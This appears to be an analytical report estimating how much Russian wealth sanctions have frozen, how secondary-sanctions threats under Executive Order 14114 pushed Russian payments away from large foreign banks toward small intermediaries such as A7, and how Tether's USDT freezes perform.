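The figure that journalists quote most often, $58 billion, is an allied total, although the FCDO described it in June 2025 as money frozen by the United States. The U.S. Treasury's *Joint Statement from the REPO Task Force* (2023) attributes it to all the members of the Russian Elites, Proxies, and Oligarchs Task Force, which are the G7 countries, Australia and the European Commission. The Department of Finance Canada's *Statement on Russian Elites, Proxies, and Oligarchs Task Force results* (2023) gave the same number two weeks earlier. Britain's press release, reproduced in UKPOL's *United Kingdom helps freeze more than £48 billion in Russian assets* (2023), converted it to pounds and also called it a joint result.

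It is less clear whether the $58 billion includes yachts and mansions. The task force described the sum as "financial accounts and economic resources" and listed luxury homes and yachts as separate achievements, but an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023) included them in the total. In sanctions law, "economic resources" can cover a house, so the two categories may overlap. Either way, the total excludes the central bank's reserves.

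There seems to be no official total for the United States alone. In early 2023 Britain had frozen about $22 billion and the EU about $18 billion, according to an AFP report in The Moscow Times. Subtracting both from $58 billion leaves about $18 billion for the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia together, if all the governments counted in the same way.

The American assets with a published value come to far less. Axios' *U.S. blocks $1B in Delaware trust tied to Russian oligarch* (2022) reports the largest, a $1 billion trust linked to the billionaire Suleiman Kerimov, which the Treasury blocked in June 2022. The Associated Press also listed six homes worth $75 million and two yachts worth $300 million each, one in San Diego and one in Fiji. Both yacht entries probably refer to the *Amadea*, which American officials seized in Fiji and moved to San Diego.

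The newest European and British totals can replace the older figures within the $58 billion, since adding them to it would count the same money twice. At round exchange rates of $1.15 to the euro, $1.30 to the pound and $1.13 to the franc, the higher EU and British totals and the Swiss total come to $78 billion. Adding the $18 billion left over from 2023 for the other four countries brings the sum to $96 billion.

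That is a generous estimate. OFSI includes assets abroad that fall under British sanctions law, so an account in Luxembourg could be counted in both the British and EU totals. The British figure also covers every company on the sanctions list, including state-owned banks such as VTB, and no government publishes the detail needed to exclude them. $58 billion is a reasonable low figure for F and $96 billion a high one.

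### What trade surpluses reveal about hidden wealth

The best-known estimate of Russian wealth abroad comes from the economists Filip Novokmet, Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman. They put it at around $800 billion in 2015, according to Quartz. That was about three times Russia's official reserves and as much as all the financial wealth Russians held at home.

They could not look into the accounts, so they inferred the sum from trade. When a country sells more to the world than it buys, it must end up with something in return, such as foreign bonds, bank deposits or companies. Suppose it exports $500 billion of goods in a year and imports $400 billion. Its residents should then own about $100 billion more abroad, or owe foreigners that much less. If the official statistics record an improvement of only $60 billion, $40 billion is missing. In simplified form:

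Hidden wealth ≈ accumulated trade surpluses − recorded growth in net foreign assets

Oil and gas gave Russia very large surpluses for years, but its recorded foreign assets grew much less. Zucman told ProMarket that the difference probably reflects unrecorded assets that people had built up in offshore centres.

The gap is an imperfect measure of hidden wealth. If Russians lost $50 billion on bad foreign investments, that money would also be missing from the statistics, although nobody hid it. Companies can also misreport the price of their exports, which distorts the surplus. And the estimate is for 2015, seven years before the freezes began. Other estimates are higher. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, estimates $1 trillion, and the previous section cites an estimate of more than $1.3 trillion.

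Frozen assets amount to 7 to 12 percent of the $800 billion in Russian offshore wealth. Most of that wealth belongs to people whom no government has ever sanctioned, and a bank that leaves their money unfrozen is not failing to enforce sanctions.

Switzerland has frozen either at most 5 percent or as much as 76 percent of the Russian assets it holds, depending on the estimate of the total. Swiss banks held at least CHF 150 billion of Russian assets in 2022, according to the country's bankers' association, quoted by Swissinfo, which gives a share of at most 5 percent. Quartz cited Swiss bank data that put the assets of Russian people and companies there at about $11 billion, which gives 76 percent. The $11 billion estimate may cover only accounts in Russian names and miss those of shell companies.

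### What the people on the lists owned

A fairer denominator is the wealth that sanctioned people hold outside Russia, since Western banks cannot freeze what they keep inside the country. Nobody seems to have published that total, but magazines and governments have estimated individual fortunes.

As a starting point, eight of the targeted men had fortunes totalling about $110 billion. Early in the war Alexey Mordashov and his family were worth $29 billion according to Forbes, or $21 billion according to Bloomberg. Potanin had about $24 billion. The British government estimated that Alisher Usmanov and Igor Shuvalov had nearly $20 billion together. Melnichenko's stakes in his two main companies were worth about $17 billion, and Aven had $4.2 billion. According to the AFP report, Abramovich had about $7 billion and Deripaska $1.7 billion after each had lost half his fortune, so they had roughly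 $14 billion and $3.4 billion before. The total is between $104 billion and $112 billion, depending on which estimate is used for Mordashov.

The estimate requires two more assumptions, both guesses. The first is how much everyone else on the lists owned. The EU alone lists more than 2,700 people and companies, but few are anywhere near as rich as Potanin. If the others together owned one to three times as much as the eight, the total is $220 billion to $440 billion.

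The share of wealth held outside Russia also limits what a freeze can reach. The richest 0.01 percent of Russians hold about 60 percent of their wealth offshore, according to research cited by ProMarket, but some of that wealth may be foreign companies that own assets in Russia. For example, an industrialist may own a Siberian steel mill through a company in Cyprus. A European bank can freeze the company's account and a court can stop him selling its shares, but the mill can keep operating. Much of Mordashov's fortune is his stake in the Russian steelmaker Severstal, so for men like him the share that a freeze can reach may be closer to 30 percent.

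The table divides the low and high estimates of frozen assets by each version of W.

| Whose wealth counts | W | If $58 billion is frozen | If $96 billion is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Russians, offshore, higher estimate | $1.3 trillion | 4% | 7% |
| All Russians, offshore, trade-surplus estimate | $800 billion | 7% | 12% |
| Listed people with $440 billion, 60 percent abroad | $264 billion | 22% | 36% |
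| Listed people with $440 billion, 30 percent abroad, or $220 billion, 60 percent abroad | $132 billion | 44% | 73% |
| Listed people with $220 billion, 30 percent abroad | $66 billion | 88% | 145% |

The last figure is impossible. If $96 billion really is frozen, either the listed people owned more than $66 billion abroad or much of the frozen money never belonged to them.

The estimated share frozen depends most on whose wealth is counted. Counting only the wealth of listed people ($132 billion) instead of that of all Russians ($800 billion) multiplies the share by six. Each of the two guesses about the listed people's fortunes can double or halve it. The dispute over how much is frozen gets most of the attention but changes the share by a factor of less than two.

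Even the bottom three rows probably overstate the share of wealth frozen, because the official totals include the assets of listed banks and companies, while W includes only personal fortunes. If half of the frozen money belonged to listed companies that none of these people owned, every rate in those rows would halve, and the lowest would be 11 percent.

Jodi Vittori, who studies corruption at Georgetown University, told AFP that the oligarchs' losses are hard to estimate because "we don't know how much they had". Transparency International UK found about 52,000 properties in Britain whose real owners are unknown. If sanctioned people own some of them, those properties are missing from the frozen totals and perhaps from published estimates of their wealth.

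The frozen share is easier to calculate for a bank because a bank has a balance sheet. After the United States sanctioned Bank Rossiya and SMP Bank in 2014, American institutions froze at least $572 million of Bank Rossiya's assets and about $65 million of SMP's. According to The Moscow Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, this was about 10 percent of Bank Rossiya's total assets in 2013 and 2 percent of SMP's. Banks placed under blocking sanctions in those years held an average of 12 percent of their assets abroad. If Bank Rossiya held a similar share abroad, American institutions froze most of what any foreign government could have reached.

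### The investors nobody meant to freeze

Some of the frozen Russian money belongs to people whom no government intended to sanction. *Collateral Freeze* (Kuleshova and Nemtsova, 2025), a study for the Boris Nemtsov Foundation, gives the most detailed account of them.

Before the war, a Russian could buy Apple shares through a banking app. The broker behind the app held the shares through the National Settlement Depository, Russia's central store of securities, which kept them at Euroclear or Clearstream. In March 2022 the two European firms stopped dealing with the Russian depository, and on 3 June the EU put it on its sanctions list. That froze the depository's accounts and everything its customers held in them, including the holdings of a 25-year-old citizen of Kazakhstan who had been saving for his education.

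A Bank of Russia official said that 5.7 trillion rubles of assets were blocked at the end of November 2022, and that retail investors owned just over 20 percent of them. At that month's exchange rate, the total was about $93 billion and the retail share about $19 billion. Elsewhere in the study, Kuleshova and Nemtsova convert the same sums to $70 billion and $14 billion, apparently at a later rate. By either conversion, retail investors lost access to about one dollar for every three or four that the allied task force reported freezing. The other 80 percent belonged to companies and banks. Some of these may have been under sanctions themselves, so not all of that share should be counted as over-blocking.

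Estimates of how many people have had assets frozen vary. The Bank of Russia said in 2022 that more than 5 million retail investors had frozen assets. In 2024 Russia arranged for investors to swap frozen foreign securities for assets that foreigners had stuck in Russia. The swap released about 570 billion rubles for 1.5 million people and left about 3.5 million with assets still frozen.

Kuleshova and Nemtsova made their own estimate from the records of one large broker, where 233,475 clients had frozen assets worth 80.9 billion rubles. Experts put the broker's market share at 7 to 10 percent, so the researchers estimated that 2.3 to 3.3 million people had frozen assets. Scaling up the money in the same way gives 0.8 to 1.2 trillion rubles, which is close to the central bank's figure for retail investors. The match may be partly luck, because the swap had released about half of that amount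 by the end of 2024.

Most of these investors had small sums at stake. More than 80 percent of the broker's affected clients held less than $1,350, and only 1.1 percent held more than $40,000, according to the introduction to Russia.Post's *How EU Sanctions Have Ensnarled the Assets of Ordinary Russians* (2025), an interview with Kuleshova. (The introduction also mistakenly gives 233,475 as the total for all Russian brokers.) An owner can apply for a licence to release the assets, but Kuleshova said this takes at least six months and sometimes never ends. She put legal fees in complicated cases at up to €60,000, which hardly anyone would pay to recover $1,350.

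The estimate assumes that one anonymous broker is typical, and it counts people with accounts at several brokers more than once. The researchers also surveyed 851 affected people, recruited largely through Telegram channels and bloggers. They acknowledge that recruiting this way overrepresented emigrants, educated and wealthy people, and critics of the Russian government, so the survey is a poor guide to the average investor. One stated aim of the study was to provide material for advocacy. Its main finding, that the freeze caught millions of people rather than thousands, does not depend on the survey, and the central bank's figures support it. But the central bank has its own reasons to publicise the harm, and Euroclear, Clearstream and the Belgian Treasury did not answer the researchers' request for data.

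These savings should not count towards F, but it is unclear how much of them it includes. The assets stuck behind the depository were worth almost three times the EU's €28 billion, so the EU figure cannot include all of those held in the EU unless most were held elsewhere. The British figure is harder to judge. Britain sanctioned the depository in June 2024, and OFSI's annual figure for Russia more than doubled that year, from £10.2 billion to £22.5 billion. OFSI does not attribute the increase to the depository, though it says Russian attempts to move assets out of it have complicated the reporting. If the $96 billion included $19 billion of small investors' money, removing it would cut a capture rate of 73 percent to 58 percent.

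Mistaken freezes look small by comparison. The CHF 140 million that Switzerland released was about 2 percent of what it had frozen, though that figure includes only the errors officials found.

### Costs to the money that escapes

A freeze can hurt its target beyond the assets it captures, so a low capture rate need not mean that it failed. Suppose a man has $100 million and a freeze catches $40 million. He moves the other $60 million to Dubai but loses a fifth of it to hurried sales, advisers' fees and worse investments. The capture rate is 40 percent, yet he has lost the use of $52 million. He may also be unable to spend the remaining $48 million in London or borrow against it in Zurich.

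The oligarchs' experience gives this argument some support. Abramovich had to sell Chelsea, and the £2.5 billion proceeds have still not gone to the humanitarian cause in Ukraine for which they were intended. His fortune and Deripaska's each halved within about a year. But these falls in wealth are weak evidence of the freezes' effect, because the war, the fall in Russian share prices and the loss of export markets also hurt unlisted owners. Deripaska had also already been under American sanctions for four years. A fair test would compare listed billionaires with similar unlisted ones.

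The British Foreign Office instead estimates how much money sanctions have denied the Russian state. Its estimate was $450 billion by February 2025, including $148 billion of lost oil revenue. It excluded private assets because it is unclear how much of them the Russian government could have requisitioned. By this measure, it hardly matters whether the allies froze 20 or 80 percent of the oligarchs' money, unless the oligarchs would have spent it on the war. Vittori thinks some oligarchs do help the war effort, for instance by supplying mercenaries and minerals or laundering money. Zucman doubts that freezing the assets of a few dozen people can have much effect, since their influence over Putin may be overestimated. He would rather freeze every offshore holding above $10 million, which he thinks would affect 10,000 to 20,000 Russians. Most of the $800 billion might then belong to targets,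 and the capture rate would start very low even if more money were frozen than today.

The right test depends on the purpose of the freeze. If it is meant to punish people or make them want a policy to change, the costs imposed on escaped money count, and a government can reasonably accept a low capture rate. If it is meant to stop someone from paying for something, money that escapes can still be spent, even if moving it was expensive. Even the capture rate can mislead then, because the freeze <!-- -->works only if the money left is less than the price. An owner of $10 billion who loses 90 percent to a freeze can still spend $1 billion.

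## Foreign banks and third countries after 2022: leakage and secondary sanctions

Money that escapes a freeze is useful to its owner only if someone will still transfer it. After February 2022, Russians increasingly relied on banks in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, China and Central Asia, where governments had not joined the Western sanctions. In December 2023, the United States threatened to cut these banks off from the dollar if they served Russia's war economy. Within months, many of the larger banks began refusing Russian payments, and much of the business moved to smaller banks and specialist intermediaries.

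### Where Russia's trade went

Free Russia Foundation (2025) reports that Russia's trade has grown since 2021 by 445 percent with Armenia, 284 percent with Kyrgyzstan and 199 percent with Belarus. These percentages look large partly because the countries are small. Turkey's trade with Russia had grown by about 55 percent by 2024, but it was worth about $43 billion a year, according to GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership*. India bought far more Russian crude oil than before the sanctions, and at a discount, according to *Bystander on the Fence* (2026), which models India and China as one large country trading with both sides.

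By 2024 Russia was settling nearly half of its foreign trade in yuan, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Meduza's *Russia’s plan to replace the dollar with the yuan failed* (2026).

Western trade bans still had an effect despite the growth of these routes. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, used Russian customs records to compare Russia's imports of goods that Western countries had stopped exporting to it with its imports of other goods. The banned goods had made up 36 percent of Russia's prewar imports by value, and imports of them fell by 55 percent after the war began. If the fall was uniform across these goods, Russia lost about a fifth of its prewar imports, not counting any replacements.

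The researchers treated the same product from two countries as two separate goods, so replacements matter a great deal here. If a factory switched from German bearings to Chinese ones, the German bearings would count as a loss even though the factory kept running.

### Lawful trade and evasion of a freeze

Most trade with Russia breaks no law in countries that imposed no sanctions, and most of it has nothing to do with frozen assets. Four hypothetical payments show how the categories differ:

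| Payment | Breaks a sanctions law? | Leakage from a freeze? |
|---|---|---|
| A Turkish company sells refrigerators to an unlisted Russian shop and receives lira | No | No |
| A listed Russian spends money that he keeps in a Dubai bank | Probably not in Dubai | Yes |
| The Dubai bank hides his name and sends his dollars through New York | Yes | Yes |
| An unlisted trader resells restricted American chips to Russia | Yes, export controls | No |

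A rise in trade with Kyrgyzstan could include all four kinds, so trade figures can't measure the leakage rate. They show how much business third-country banks had to handle, some of which was for blocked people and companies.

### What Executive Order 14114 threatened

President Biden signed the order on 22 December 2023. According to *Impact of Recent U.S. Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions* (2024), a guide by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the Treasury could penalise a foreign bank for handling a "significant" transaction for anyone blocked for working in Russia's technology, defence, construction, aerospace or manufacturing sectors. It could also penalise a bank for any service involving Russia's military-industrial base, such as processing a payment for machine tools, bearings or chip-making materials bound for Russia. Even keeping an account open could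 expose a bank to penalties. The order covered brokers, insurers and dealers in precious metals as well as banks.

None of these dealings had to have any connection with the United States. A bank could lose its access to dollars for moving lira between two accounts in Istanbul, even if the transfer broke no US law.

Many secondary sanctions apply only to banks that act knowingly, but under this order a bank could face penalties even if it did not know what it was doing and had taken reasonable care. This is probably because a knowledge test gives banks a reason not to ask questions. Payment records for bearings rarely mention a tank factory, so officials would struggle to prove that the bank knew where the bearings were going. Consistent with this explanation, OFAC advised banks to look for customers with links to the listed sectors, send questionnaires to those who export the listed goods,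 and get written assurances that they do no business with Russia's military industry.

The omission also gave banks a reason to refuse lawful Russian business. If careful checks do not protect a bank, its safest policy is to have no Russian customers.

The Treasury could punish a bank by blocking its property or by closing or restricting its correspondent accounts in the United States. Losing those accounts would disrupt dollar payments for all of the bank's customers, including an exporter who has never sold anything to Russia, and many of them would probably move to a competitor. The threat therefore puts much more than the bank's Russian business at stake. In simplified form, a bank that cares only about profit should refuse Russian business if:

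p × D > R

A bank has reason to stop serving Russian customers when pD > R, where p is the chance that Washington cuts the bank off, D is the profit it would then lose, and R is its profit from Russian business. If a bank earns $5 million from Russian customers and would lose $1 billion without access to dollars, a chance above 0.5 percent is enough to make it stop. A small bank with the same Russian business but only $10 million to lose would continue unless the chance exceeded 50 percent.

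### How banks responded in 2024

Turkish banks were rejecting Russian payments by January. In early February the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that a major Chinese bank had halted all settlements with Russia. By the end of that month, according to Cleary Gottlieb, banks in Turkey, China, the UAE and Central Asia were reportedly delaying or refusing payments.

In Turkey, the threat had disrupted or slowed some payments for Russian oil and for Turkish exports, seven people familiar with the matter told Reuters (Psaledakis, Lawder and Shalal, *Exclusive-Treasury says US warning to banks slows Russia financial flows*). The order did not explicitly target energy, so some of the disruption probably went further than Washington intended.

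In the same article, Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo said that Treasury data, including reports from financial institutions, showed a decline in flows between Russia and countries such as Turkey, the UAE and Kazakhstan. Large banks had requested meetings to ask how to keep their access to the dollar. Adeyemo was defending his department's policy and gave no figures, but the accounts from Turkey support his claim. The United States had not yet sanctioned any foreign bank under the order.

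In April, China's larger banks stopped accepting yuan payments from Russian companies. In May, according to GIS Reports, a growing number of Russian companies made direct arrangements with smaller Chinese banks. Presidents Putin and Xi met that month and reportedly agreed that specially authorised banks near the border would open accounts for Russian importers.

OFAC responded on 12 June by widening its definition of Russia's military-industrial base to include everyone already blocked under its Russia sanctions. That included Sberbank and VTB, so foreign banks now had to worry about even ordinary payments from customers of Russia's two largest banks. The Russian arm of the Austrian bank Raiffeisen had stopped outgoing dollar payments a week before the United States sanctioned the Moscow Exchange that month. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, cites this as evidence that even the prospect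 of secondary sanctions changes behaviour.

Charter'97's *Bloomberg* (2026) reports that banks delayed, froze or returned more payments from Russia after the June decision. FDD found that yuan payments froze for three weeks at one point, after which Russian companies shifted to smaller Chinese intermediaries. China's trade with Russia had fallen sharply after the original threat but began to recover in the second half of the year.

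Because returned payments are not frozen, these refusals made Russian money harder to spend without necessarily raising the capture rate.

The sequence also does not prove that the threat caused the fall in trade, because there was no comparison group. The closest controlled evidence comes from another 2025 paper by Egorov and colleagues. They found that imports into Russia began to fall many months before sanctions applied to them, and that imports of some goods that were never sanctioned fell because those goods seemed likely to be next. The threat of further sanctions reduced Russia's imports over 2022 and 2023 by roughly 6 percent, or about a month and a half's worth. That supports the view that threats can work without penalties. But nearly all of the period came before the December 2023 order, and the paper measured trade in goods rather than the behaviour of banks.

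### When one route closes

When a route through one third country closed, another usually opened, according to *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The analysis covers more than 6,000 US designations under the main Russia sanctions order, as well as trade in goods with possible military uses.

About 17 percent of the designations, or more than 1,000, targeted non-Russian people and companies outside Russia, mostly in China, the UAE and Turkey. Their share rose from just over 5 percent in 2022 to about 33 percent in 2025, as Washington focused more on intermediaries.

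Turkish exports of sensitive items to Russia fell through 2023 and 2024 as the designations accumulated. Over the same period, exports from India rose, followed by those from other countries. The combined volume through these intermediary countries declined, but the timing of the decline only loosely matched particular designations. According to the analysis, each round of secondary sanctions displaced the trade instead of stopping it.

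Direct exports of these items from the sanctioning countries to Russia collapsed after February 2022 and never recovered, but Russia's total imports of them largely recovered within a year, mainly because China and Hong Kong replaced the missing supplies. Russia had to pay more and accept lower quality.

This recovery is weak evidence against the effectiveness of Executive Order 14114, because it happened before Biden signed the order. The Turkish decline is weak evidence in the order's favour, because it also began before the signing, in 2023. The trade data also cover only goods, so a Turkish bank could have refused every payment for Indian goods without appearing in them. The displacement finding is most convincing for trading companies, which people can set up quickly. A bank is harder to replace because it needs a licence, depositors and relationships with other banks.

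### Which foreign banks the US and the EU have sanctioned

Very few of the designations have targeted banks. A New York Times analysis, published in 2025 by Deccan Herald, found that fewer than 30 of the 6,000 names were large firms based outside Russia, and only five of those were financial firms. Of the ten largest settlements for sanctions violations since 2014, eight were with financial institutions, but only two of these involved Russia, and neither was with a bank.

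The United States has acted against smaller banks. In January 2025 it blocked Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan over dealings with a sanctioned Russian bank. Later that year the EU listed two regional Chinese banks for handling transactions with Russia. The EU continues to add names to its sanctions list, including 12 people and 101 organisations on 16 November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Пакетное продолжение* (2026). But the EU cannot threaten to cut anyone off from the dollar. Maria Snegovaya, a researcher at CSIS, told the New York Times that Europeans lack the means to enforce their sanctions.

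Washington still threatens secondary sanctions, though lately mostly over Iran. On 24 August 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign to cut off Iran's remaining trading partners. Within days the Treasury took a step towards excluding a major Egyptian bank's UAE operations from the US financial system, L'Orient Today reported. On 4 September it blocked Golden Global, an Istanbul investment bank that it accused of moving tens of millions of dollars for Iran's Revolutionary Guards (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime’s Financial Lifelines in Türkiye*). Golden Global was the first bank in a NATO country targeted in the campaign, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

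Golden Global was a very small target compared with China's state banks. Amiri and Wilks (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *US issues sanctions on Turkish bank* that the wider campaign had so far "fallen flat" because threats against a group of countries that could include China and India had quickly turned into warnings and negotiations. Vedomosti reported in *Китайский МИД высказался против американских санкций в отношении банков* (2026) that China's foreign ministry had already rejected possible US sanctions on Chinese banks over Iran as unlawful.

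The Iranian campaign affects Russian payments. In September the United States designated VTB a second time, now for helping Iran evade sanctions (U.S. Treasury, *Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping Iran Evade Sanctions*). VTB's American assets had already been frozen for more than four years, so the new designation was probably aimed at the foreign banks that still deal with it. The Treasury warned that these banks now faced an additional risk of secondary sanctions, according to BFM.ru's *США расширили санкции против ВТБ из-за связей с Ираном* (2026).

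Washington has also extended the threat of secondary sanctions to other kinds of business. FREE Policy Briefs' *U.S. Sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil* explains that the sanctions announced on the two oil companies in October 2025 put their trading partners around the world at risk. In May 2026 a new order on Cuba copied the provision on foreign banks from the Russia programme.

### How payments run now

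The yuan's share of payments for Russian exports has halved since its 2024 peak, to 22 percent, and Russian companies now receive 69 percent of their export revenue from Asia in rubles, according to Bank of Russia figures that Charter'97 cites. Payments have not shifted back to the dollar. Chinese banks became wary of Russian payments even in yuan, because they need dollars for the rest of their business.

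In June 2026, Sberbank's first deputy chairman, Alexander Vedyakhin, said that payment routes had become "many times more complex" and needed additional intermediary banks that often rejected payments without a detailed explanation (reported in Ma (2026), *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?*). He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American threats. People at companies that arrange payments to China gave Bloomberg a similar account and said that no channel guarantees success.

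The largest known intermediary is A7, a payments company with Russian state backing. It claimed in January 2026 to process more than 2,000 transactions a day and to have handled 7.5 trillion rubles ($91.5 billion) in total. That would equal about 13 percent of Russia's foreign trade transactions in 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026). A7 may have exaggerated to attract customers. Treasury investigators identified more than $17 billion passing through companies that A7 used to disguise payments, less than a fifth of A7's claimed total.

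Leaked records support the idea that A7 is very large. In *Sanctions-evading China-bound billions turn untraceable in Moscow*, Rowley and Baghdasaryan (2026) reported that A7 processed at least 283 tons of cash rubles, worth more than $14 billion, between November 2024 and July 2025. They found that much of the money came from cash brought to wholesale markets, which makes its origin untraceable.

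The United States sanctioned some of A7's companies in August 2025 and the whole network on 1 October 2026. It also proposed a rule barring transfers that involve the companies A7 uses. It is too early to know whether these measures will stop the network or move its customers elsewhere.

Not all of A7's volume is evasion of a freeze. Some of the cash may pay for Chinese clothes that traders sell at the same markets. When banks refuse lawful and unlawful payments alike, lawful traders use the same intermediaries as blocked companies, which makes it harder for investigators to tell them apart. Some business has also moved to cryptocurrencies, including stablecoins tied to the ruble.

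Small banks still have a role. According to BlackSeaNews (*WSJ*), the Wall Street Journal reported on 5 November 2026 that a little-known Chinese bank was handling transactions worth billions for Russia and Iran.

### Does the threat still work?

Adeyemo based his case on what banks could lose, saying that a large bank's Russian business "pales in comparison" with its dollar business. In an earlier case, European companies gave up their Iranian business to keep their access to dollars after the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, even though the EU still supported the nuclear agreement with Iran (Kyiv School of Economics [KSE], 2025). France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX in January 2019 to process lawful trade with Iran without dollars. It completed its first transaction more than a year later, handled only a few others and closed in 2023.

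Oil tankers allow a rough comparison of American and European sanctions threats. The amount of Russian oil carried on tankers under US sanctions fell from an average of 35 million barrels a month in 2023 and 2024 to 7 million in 2025, which Brookings attributes to fear of secondary sanctions. Separately, Brookings found that European tanker sanctions had a limited effect on Russian oil exports, probably in part because the United States did not join them. The two results measure different things, since oil can move to unsanctioned tankers without exports falling. Brookings judged that the American effect was fading by 2026.

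Critics doubt that Washington will carry out its threat against a major bank. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank, called big Chinese banks nearly "unsanctionable", because cutting one off could leave American companies unable to pay their suppliers and might destabilise global finance. Halkbank's escape without a fine may have led other banks to doubt the threat too. Daniel Tannebaum, a former Treasury official, said that companies "have short memories, and have forgotten some of the pain".

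Yet large Chinese banks were among those that stopped taking Russian payments in 2024. By the formula above, they had so much to lose that even a very small chance of being cut off was too high. Like the earlier penalties, the threat seems weakest against firms that do hardly any business in dollars, such as a border bank or a trading company. Washington can easily sanction such firms, but others can replace them.

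The critics also argue that the threat encourages countries to build payment systems beyond American reach, which would weaken future sanctions. GIS Reports considers this more likely than lasting compliance, and points to India's rupee accounts for foreign banks and to plans by the BRICS group of large developing countries for a shared settlement system. China's payment system, CIPS, now handles more than $100 billion a day, according to CSIS, but that total includes ordinary Chinese trade with the whole world. The yuan's retreat in Russia also suggests that a payment system is of limited use if its member banks fear losing access to dollars. So far Russia's main alternatives have been rubles and intermediaries such as A7, which work but seem slow and unreliable.

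On the current evidence, the threat of secondary sanctions changed how large banks behaved and made Russian payments harder, but it displaced much of the business instead of ending it. How much it displaced is unknown. The best test would use payment records from several third countries to compare banks that depend heavily on dollars with banks that don't, before and after December 2023. For example, if Russian payments fell by $10 billion at the dollar-dependent banks and rose by $8 billion at other banks and intermediaries, the threat would have stopped a fifth of that business and displaced the rest. Repeating the comparison each year would show whether the effect fades.

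Fees would also be useful evidence. If sending money from Russia to China costs 1 percent before a threat and 5 percent two years later, the threat still has some effect, even if payment volume has fully recovered. Whether the United States would punish a very large bank is harder to test, because that would require proof that such a bank had knowingly handled significant payments for blocked Russians, and then a US decision on how to respond.

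## Stablecoin freezes, 2017 to 2026: what escapes before an address is blocked

Some of the business that banks refused moved to stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency, usually the dollar. The companies that issue the two largest, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, can freeze the tokens at any address (the equivalent of an account number). Every transfer is public, so outsiders can calculate how much an address held when the issuer froze it and how much had already left. Bank secrecy usually prevents them from doing this for bank accounts. In the MidFirst case, for example, OFAC gave the time of the designation to the minute but never published the balances.

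### How an issuer freezes an address

USDT and USDC exist as entries on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together. USDT circulates mainly on Ethereum and Tron. On each, a program called a smart contract records how many tokens every address holds and carries out transfers. Once the issuer adds an address to the contract's blacklist, the contract rejects every transfer out of that address, wherever its owner lives, though the address can still receive tokens.

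Tether can also delete the tokens at a frozen address, which goes further than an asset freeze because a freeze leaves ownership unchanged. On 18 June 2025 it deleted just under $196 million in tokens in 24 seconds, according to *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026), an audit by Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data. Each token is a claim on the assets Tether holds in reserve, so deletion ends the owner's claim but leaves the assets with Tether. Tether can then issue new tokens to someone else, as it has done for users who accidentally sent theirs to an unusable address.

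A stablecoin issuer can freeze an address without waiting for a sanctions designation. In *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied 2,113 addresses that Tether or Circle had frozen on Ethereum and found only 41 on OFAC's list. They linked another 139 to court cases, and 461 had sent the kind of transfers that phishing fraudsters use. The reasons for the rest are not public, but most stablecoin freezes seem to have little to do with sanctions. Issuers may soon have less choice about when to act, because the GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, requires them to be able to freeze or destroy tokens and to comply with lawful orders.

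The ledger does not show who owns an address, and one person can control hundreds. Outsiders can therefore measure what an address held, but seldom its owner's total holdings, the W in the capture rate.

### What Tether has frozen

Bitquery counted 11,085 USDT freezes by Tether on Ethereum and Tron from the first one in November 2017 to 12 August 2026. They covered 11,045 addresses that held $5.85 billion at the time. More than four fifths of these freezes happened after the start of 2024, and 72 percent were on Tron.

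No blockchain stores past balances, so Bitquery reconstructed them by adding all transfers into each address before the freeze and subtracting all transfers out. Tether's contract publishes the exact amount whenever the company deletes a balance, which let Bitquery check its results. They matched to the cent in 2,270 of 2,288 cases. The value frozen, F, is therefore much better established for stablecoins than the official totals are for Russian assets.

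Bitquery also found that Tether had frozen all 180 addresses on OFAC's list, 80 on Ethereum and 100 on Tron. The Ethereum figure looks low, since *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem* (Zola, Medina and Orduna, 2024) puts the number of Ethereum addresses on the list at about 150 in February 2024. OFAC removed the mixing service Tornado Cash from the list in 2025, which probably explains much of the difference.

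The perfect score does not measure how quickly Tether acted. Bitquery tried to measure the lag from designation to freeze but gave up, because OFAC publishes the date it designated a person or company but not the date it added each address. A simple calculation gave a median lag of 2,773 days and included addresses that Tether had apparently frozen 16 years after designation, on a blockchain that did not exist when OFAC acted. The score also counts a frozen address as a success even if its owner had emptied it years earlier.

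### Does speed decide how much is caught?

Bitquery concluded that Tether's success depends almost entirely on how fast it acts. It grouped the addresses by the time between their first incoming payment and the freeze, then calculated what share of all the money they had received was gone.

| Time from first payment to freeze | Share gone, Ethereum | Share gone, Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41% | 72% |
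| 8 to 30 days | 72% | 82% |
| 31 to 180 days | 72% | 95% |
| More than 180 days | 88% | 99% |

Speed must matter to some extent, because an issuer can only freeze money that is still there. But a table like this would show a rise even if nobody were trying to escape a freeze. Suppose a shopkeeper receives $10,000 in USDT on the first of every month and spends it all before the next payment. If Tether freezes the address just after the first payment, it catches $10,000 and none of the money has gone. If it freezes the address just after the twelfth, it still catches $10,000, but 92 percent of the money received has gone.

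Bitquery also starts counting the delay too early for some addresses. An owner may use an address lawfully for a year before any stolen money arrives. If Tether froze the address the day after the money arrived, Bitquery would still record a delay of a year.

On Ethereum, the share gone was almost the same after 8 to 30 days (71.9 percent) as after 31 to 180 days (71.7 percent). Bitquery wrote that the share rises steadily with delay on both networks, but this is true only of Tron. If speed decided almost everything, a delay several times longer should have raised the share on Ethereum too.

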